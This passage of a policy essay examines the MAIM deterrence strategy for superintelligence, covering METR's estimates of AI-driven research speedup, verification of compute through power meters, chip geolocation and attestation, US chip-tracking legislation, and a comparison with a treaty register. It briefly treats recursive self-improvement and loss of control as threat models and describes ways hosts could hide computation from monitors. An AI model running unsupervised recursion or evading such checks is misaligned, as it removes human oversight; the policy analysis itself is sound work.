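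The volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. METR, an outside AI evaluation group, provides a better one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

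This is still AI-assisted research, and well short of the tenfold speedup in the paper's example. So Anthropic has probably not crossed Hendrycks's line, but it may be close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

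METR's work also gives some idea of what inspectors could learn. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR reports that even with this access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain.

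In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold already. A recursion run by thousands of autonomous AIs should be easier to recognise than a doubling of research speed. But if the line is any earlier than such a recursion, foreign spies will have trouble telling whether a rival has crossed it, since even invited evaluators could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

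Anthropic also had METR withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had seen this material, but inspectors from a rival state would face much stronger objections because they would work for the competitor.

### Arnold's four observability problems

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states that cannot observe each other's AI progress well could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack over an imaginary one. The first of his four reasons is that states would watch chips, computing power and datacenters, which are relatively easy to track, but progress also depends on algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost considerably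 less to develop than American frontier models. Chips can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and infer a race to superintelligence, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service.

Rapid AI development makes these mistakes more dangerous, because a laboratory might deploy a breakthrough before rivals understood what had happened. Even if that never happens, each government knows that the other fears it, and a government that expects its rival to strike on suspicion has a reason to strike first.

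Intelligence services would also have to watch many places at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each somewhat decentralised. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although many of them publish their models. If China can see more of American AI than America can see of Chinese AI, America has to rely more on guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once AI development becomes less centralised, but Arnold warns that these tools may not exist until progress has passed critical thresholds.

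His last concern is that spying can itself cause escalation. The access that lets a state monitor a rival's research also lets it steal that research, and the victim can't easily tell whether the spies intend to monitor or steal. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced. Its rivals would then have to doubt reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence.

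Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the problem on the race for superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They say MAIM's transparency measures would reduce it. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it also means that MAIM's advantage over an ordinary race depends heavily on those measures. If states prepared their cyberattacks first and put off the inspections, the situation could become more dangerous than before.

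### Higher stakes and false alarms

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters so much here. Let *p* be a state's belief that its rival is close to superintelligence, *D* its loss if the rival comes to dominate it, and *E* the cost of attacking. The state attacks when

*p* × *D* > *E*.

Suppose *E* is 10. The state then attacks once *p* exceeds 10% if *D* is 100, or 1% if *D* is 1,000. A government that accepts the paper's view of the stakes may therefore attack on evidence it would dismiss in another dispute.

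Suppose that a rival is close in 1 case out of 200, and that a warning system detects 90% of the real cases but also gives an alarm in 10% of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only about 4%. That is too low for an attack when *D* is 100 but more than enough when *D* is 1,000, and about 96% of the attacks would then hit a harmless project. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1%, there would be far fewer attacks, but about two thirds of them would still be mistakes.

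The formula assumes that an attack always works and ignores the chance that waiting will bring better evidence. Accounting for either would make a state more cautious. So would fear of nuclear retaliation, which could make *E* as large as *D*, and then no suspicion would justify an attack. Covert sabotage has much milder consequences than a missile strike, so states would probably use it on the weakest evidence. Most false alarms would then lead to attacks low on the escalation ladder, and the danger would be how the victim responded.

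### What verification can do so far

States have some experience finding hidden facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections for undeclared clusters of AI chips. It also borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that nobody is adding hidden rooms or pipes. Similar visits to datacenters could look for rooms that might hold undeclared chips. Such checks become less useful as developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

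Identifying the work inside a known datacenter is harder. One method is to look for large jobs, since training a large AI model typically occupies thousands of chips for many days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method's feasibility as low between states, because a state that controls a whole datacenter can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. The paper gives a medium rating to monitoring how the chips within a server communicate, and estimates that this would take less than a year to develop. But training and everyday use may produce similar communication patterns.

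Inspectors could also measure the chips' electricity use with a meter outside the chips, where the host's software cannot alter the reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined how well this works against a host that is trying to cheat in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The host controls settings that affect how much energy each operation needs, such as the number format and the voltage, so it can do more computation for the same reading by using less energy per operation.

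They calculated from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest set of additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, this figure fell to about 6%.

That is an improvement, but it depends on the host's cooperation and on proof that the declared work ran. The experiment also measured only how much computation was done, not what kind. This could help states enforce a limit on computing power, but Hendrycks's red line depends on whether an AI is doing research alone or under human direction, which the meter can't detect.

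Several other methods are still only designs. Kimpson and colleagues write that a chip's activity counters would need tamper-resistant connections and monitoring firmware that can prove its integrity, neither of which exists yet. They add that software for classifying workloads becomes less accurate when the operator disguises the work. None of these studies demonstrates an AI inspector that could read and reliably assess a hostile laboratory's code.

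### Lessons from arms control

Even with better instruments, rivals would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk rather than scientific results. The treaty that both countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

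Nuclear experts Ankit Panda and James McKeon also regard politics as the main obstacle to verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's job of checking that civilian nuclear programmes are civilian from arms control, in which states check each other's compliance with an agreement. MAIM would combine the difficulties of both, because a state's main rival would be checking whether its commercial datacenters were really commercial.

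Daley expects attempts to verify limits on AI to create a feedback loop. The host fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts the data they receive. This leaves doubts about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and the host becomes more fearful. AI could make the loop worse, because a system that helps detect a forbidden training run can also infer other things from the same records. Even if an AI inspector reported only whether the host was complying, a long series of its reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

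Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors' equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether the approach would work against a hostile state.

A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, objects to agreed limits on more basic grounds. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. NIPP (2026) says the real contest is over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. Daley accepts that computing power is only a temporary stand-in for what AI can do, since some models gain new abilities without another training run. He still thinks computing power is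 worth monitoring for now, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

Daley writes that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that states have agreed in advance. The scientists who designed much of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty spent two decades on it. Daley thinks AI experts will have to work in much shorter cycles and could start joint tests before their governments reach an agreement.

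His proposal assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. He concedes that if a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have no incentive to accept monitoring. MAIM is based on the belief that a lead could be decisive. Voluntary inspections are therefore least likely in the situation for which Hendrycks and colleagues want them, so the threat of sabotage has to provide the incentive. Hendrycks and Khoja make much the same point when they write that states will not hurry to adopt verification without a strong cause. But a leading country that doubts its rivals would attack can refuse to let their inspectors in.

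## Tracking AI chips, and how the plan differs from an international compute register

Chips are easier to track than research because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, which means knowing where each one is. Their appendix lists the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown as one measure of progress.

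Hendrycks and colleagues call this compute security and place it under nonproliferation, because terrorists and small pariah states may not respond to threats, so governments have to deny them the means. They justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Deterrence and nonproliferation also depend on each other, since an escalation ladder does little good if large stocks of chips reach groups that nobody can deter.

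### One chip under licence

Under the proposal, an American company selling chips to a datacenter operator in Singapore, for example, would first apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. It would apply through an existing agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. Companies with a good record could be exempt from licensing, but only if they reported every resale or relocation.

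After delivery, enforcement officers visit the datacenter and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Between visits, they can monitor the site through tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. If the operator has moved the chips, it faces fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, officials verify that the operator has decommissioned it, because the operator could otherwise report it as scrapped and sell it on the black market.

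Most of this is ordinary customs work and could start quickly, but it takes a lot of officers. Cameras reduce the number of visits, though they can show only that the racks are still there, not that they hold the original chips. Satellites can find a large undeclared datacenter, but not a few hundred chips in a warehouse.

In the paper's example of smuggling, a company in Singapore reroutes its chips to China. This is an odd illustration of a measure against rogue actors, because China is one of the great powers that the strategy is meant to deter and cooperate with. The controls evidently also protect the American lead, which makes them harder to present to Beijing as a shared safeguard.

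### What the chip itself can report

Hendrycks and colleagues would supplement the paperwork with changes to firmware, the code closest to the hardware. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have security features that protect corporate data, and a firmware update could adapt these features without redesigning the chips.

One such feature is a location check. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

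*v* × *t* / 2.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. It is probably nearer than that, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. An operator can make the chip look farther away by holding back the reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because the signal can't go faster than the fibre allows. (Radio can, at about 300 km per millisecond. An inspector who feared that someone had built a radio link would have to widen the limit to 1,500 km.)

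For a landmark in Singapore, either limit is good enough. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there or on the mainland beyond. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under two milliseconds to rule China out. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres and consider this enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country, though an error of hundreds of kilometres would be too large near a border.

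The calculation also assumes that the right chip is responding. If a smuggler extracts the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen, a decoy in Singapore can reply in its place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks based only on software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It still considers them a cheap and powerful deterrent to large-scale smuggling, because smuggling a whole datacenter would require faking the locations of many thousands of chips. That argument is good for criminal gangs but weaker for a state with its own chip engineers and years to work on the problem.

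Remote attestation detects altered firmware. Typically, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the code it is running and signs it, and a remote authority compares the fingerprint with the approved version. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, a chip that passed would receive a new time-limited authorisation. A chip would shut itself down if it had crossed a border, if it showed signs of tampering or if its licence had expired. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares this to an owner disabling a stolen iPhone.

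Besides stopping smugglers, this would let whoever issues the authorisations shut down a foreign datacenter by withholding them, which amounts to a maiming attack without hackers or missiles. A country that bought such chips would have to trust the issuer not to withhold them in an unrelated dispute.

Firmware could also let each chip connect only to others on an approved list, so that a smuggler who collected several thousand could not join them into a cluster and train a large model. Chips might need permission to switch from running models to training them. Physical additions such as seals and motion sensors would make it harder to open or move the hardware unnoticed.

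Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, and to improve as new generations of chips replace old ones, but they don't claim that any of them is perfectly secure. They see nonproliferation as a way to give governments time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment, not as a permanent solution.

### Chip-tracking law in late 2026

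The United States is close to adopting part of this programme. In May 2025 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into AI chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

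The industry long disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Engineers have already demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). On November 30 Nvidia also announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

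Nvidia has also shifted on whether AI chips are being diverted. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The bill is narrower than the paper's plan, and it lets the Commerce Department choose the method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which "periodic" on-site audits would be enough and no chip would have to report anything. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits, so the people being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the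 auditors arrived. The committee's version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

The bill also does not require chips to disable themselves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from an affiliate of Hendrycks's organisation, says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Either way, a chip that turned up in Shenzhen could report its position and keep working. American officials could punish the seller and stop the next shipment, but they could not get the chip back.

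The most important difference for relations with China is that the committee's text covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so datacenters in the United States would not have to account for theirs.

### China's response

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States begins to treat AI chips like fissile material, China will track its own chips. They point to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. Both countries wanted to keep those materials from terrorists, just as the United States and China should want to keep AI chips from them.

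So far China has treated chip tracking as a threat. In the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American efforts to track chips' locations and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). When Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology and of hampering Chinese companies (full statement in Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The statement was about all three bills, two of which restrict what China can buy, so it does not show how Beijing would react to tracking alone.

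The comparison with Nunn-Lugar fails on this point because that programme helped Russia keep control of materials it already owned, while the American bills try to keep chips out of China, as supporters of tracking say. China may well decide to guard its chips against terrorists for its own reasons, but an American law that exempts American datacenters does little to set an example.

American records will also cover less of China's computing power as China makes more of its own chips, because chips that aren't exported don't appear in export licences. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that China spends as much each year on domestic chip manufacturing as the CHIPS Act, a large package of American subsidies, provides in total.

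### What a treaty register would change

An international compute register would cover those chips too, if states declared them honestly. The closest existing model is the IAEA. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to it, its own inspectors check the declarations, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. Such a register can support rules ranging from disclosure to a complete halt.

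In a 2023 *TIME* article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for halting frontier AI development. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, he called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed. The table compares the plan in "Superintelligence Strategy" with a moratorium that would combine an IAEA-style register with Yudkowsky's enforcement.

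| | "Superintelligence Strategy" | Moratorium with a register |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | Each exporting state | An international body |
| What companies or states declare | Chips sold, their buyers, resales and moves | All large clusters, including the government's own |
| Who inspects | The exporting state's officers; for rival projects, spies or agreed inspectors | The international body |
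| What triggers action | A diverted chip, or a rival's intelligence recursion | An undeclared cluster, or forbidden training in a declared one |
| Who enforces | The exporting state, with penalties; rival states, with sabotage | The members, in the last resort with airstrikes |

The paper's plan keeps chip tracking and deterrence mostly separate. Chip records help to catch smugglers, while the threat of sabotage restrains rival governments, and the records do not show whether a government has begun a recursion. An international register would use one set of records both to catch smugglers and to restrain governments. It would also allow states to act earlier, since an undeclared cluster would be a violation even before anyone had trained a dangerous model on it.

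In return, governments would have to disclose much more, telling their rivals how much computing power they had and where it was, including what their armed forces used. Under the paper's plan, a government can track the chips it exports without revealing anything about its own, which is probably why the American version is so close to becoming law.

### The case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the voluntary moratorium strategy, in which the great powers halt AI development either at once or when tests reveal a hazardous ability, such as hacking. They argue that armies want these abilities, so a test that revealed one might encourage further development. They also argue that states cannot verify a halt, so each would suspect the others of working in secret and would carry on itself. Without the threat of force, they expect states to break the treaty and some to attempt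 a recursion.

Yudkowsky's proposal answers the last objection because a moratorium enforced by airstrikes isn't voluntary in the paper's sense. To a country that never signed, such an airstrike would look much like a maiming attack. The treaty therefore has the same credibility problem as MAIM. A coalition that would hesitate to bomb a datacenter in a nuclear-armed state under MAIM would probably hesitate under a treaty as well, although a clear rule and a group of allies might make the strike easier to justify.

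The paper's position on verification is hard to hold consistently. It dismisses a moratorium partly because verification mechanisms are absent, yet it expects states to adopt verification measures during the standoff and cites MIRI's work on such mechanisms in support. If the tools can be ready in time for the standoff, they can also be ready for a moratorium. Some checks would be easier under a moratorium, because inspectors would need to find large clusters and stop big training runs, but would not have to judge whether the AIs inside were doing research without humans.

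The paper's reply is that MAIM can begin without the tools, since spies and hackers already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. A moratorium, however, has to work from its first day, because if one side cheats in the first year, the other loses ground it may not recover.

Supporters of a treaty have the most trouble answering the objection about armies, because a register that can reveal a broken promise still can't make a state want to promise in the first place. They usually answer that a government that understood the danger of losing control of its own superintelligence would want everyone to stop, itself included. "Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that danger and calls loss of control the likely result of a recursion at full speed, but it also warns that leaders who fear defeat by a rival may accept a double-digit chance of catastrophe.

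### Where the two approaches meet

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Yudkowsky partly about whether threats or an agreement should come first. They describe escalation ladders, transparency and verification as the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, and argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a robust way to detect and block violations. They would therefore start with threats to push states towards an agreement, while Yudkowsky would use threats to protect an agreement already made.

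In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the paper's defender comes close to proposing a register. The commenter suggests that states valuing mutual vulnerability might keep their computing power centralised even when they no longer had to, and might disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. A register would cover the amount and location, but establishing what the computing power is doing requires inspections inside datacenters, which are much harder.

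In MIRI's essay, Abecassis accepts that states will not stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, and he keeps deterrence. But he would move the red line earlier, from automated research to the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Inspectors can see a chip factory or a huge datacenter, and a state could block either one long before a recursion. He also suggests inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI, so that a rival has something to gain by holding back.

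This solves much of the observation problem and would give chip records a role in deterrence that they lack in "Superintelligence Strategy". But it would prevent all advanced AI development, not just the most dangerous form, and Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay other benefits. A limit on large datacenters would also come late, because companies have already built many. States would have to freeze the existing ones, dismantle some, or set the limit above them and hope that better algorithms did not make it irrelevant.

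Hendrycks and colleagues present treaty bodies as the historical counterparts to their plan. In a table of low, medium and high control, they put the plan under medium control, beside the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons ban. They put an AI pause under high control, along with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under international authority. The likeness to the IAEA and OPCW is loose, because both bodies receive declarations from states and send their own inspectors, and the paper proposes no such body for AI.

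The plan would eventually need an international register. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. Their conclusion describes a future in which AI makes the great powers richer and relations between them improve. States then allow a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with an agreed division of the benefits. They want the risk kept very low, near the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. People would have to inspect the work as it progressed, which would make it much slower.

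Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not say who would supervise the slow recursion. Earlier in the paper they mention an international consortium for building advanced AI, a "CERN for AI", but set it aside because it has attracted less interest from policymakers. Yet a supervised recursion would need something similar. It would also need a way to show that nobody was running a faster recursion elsewhere, since a state that suspected one would have strong reason to abandon the slow version. To show this, the supervisors would have to know where the world's large computing clusters were, including those in the United States and China.
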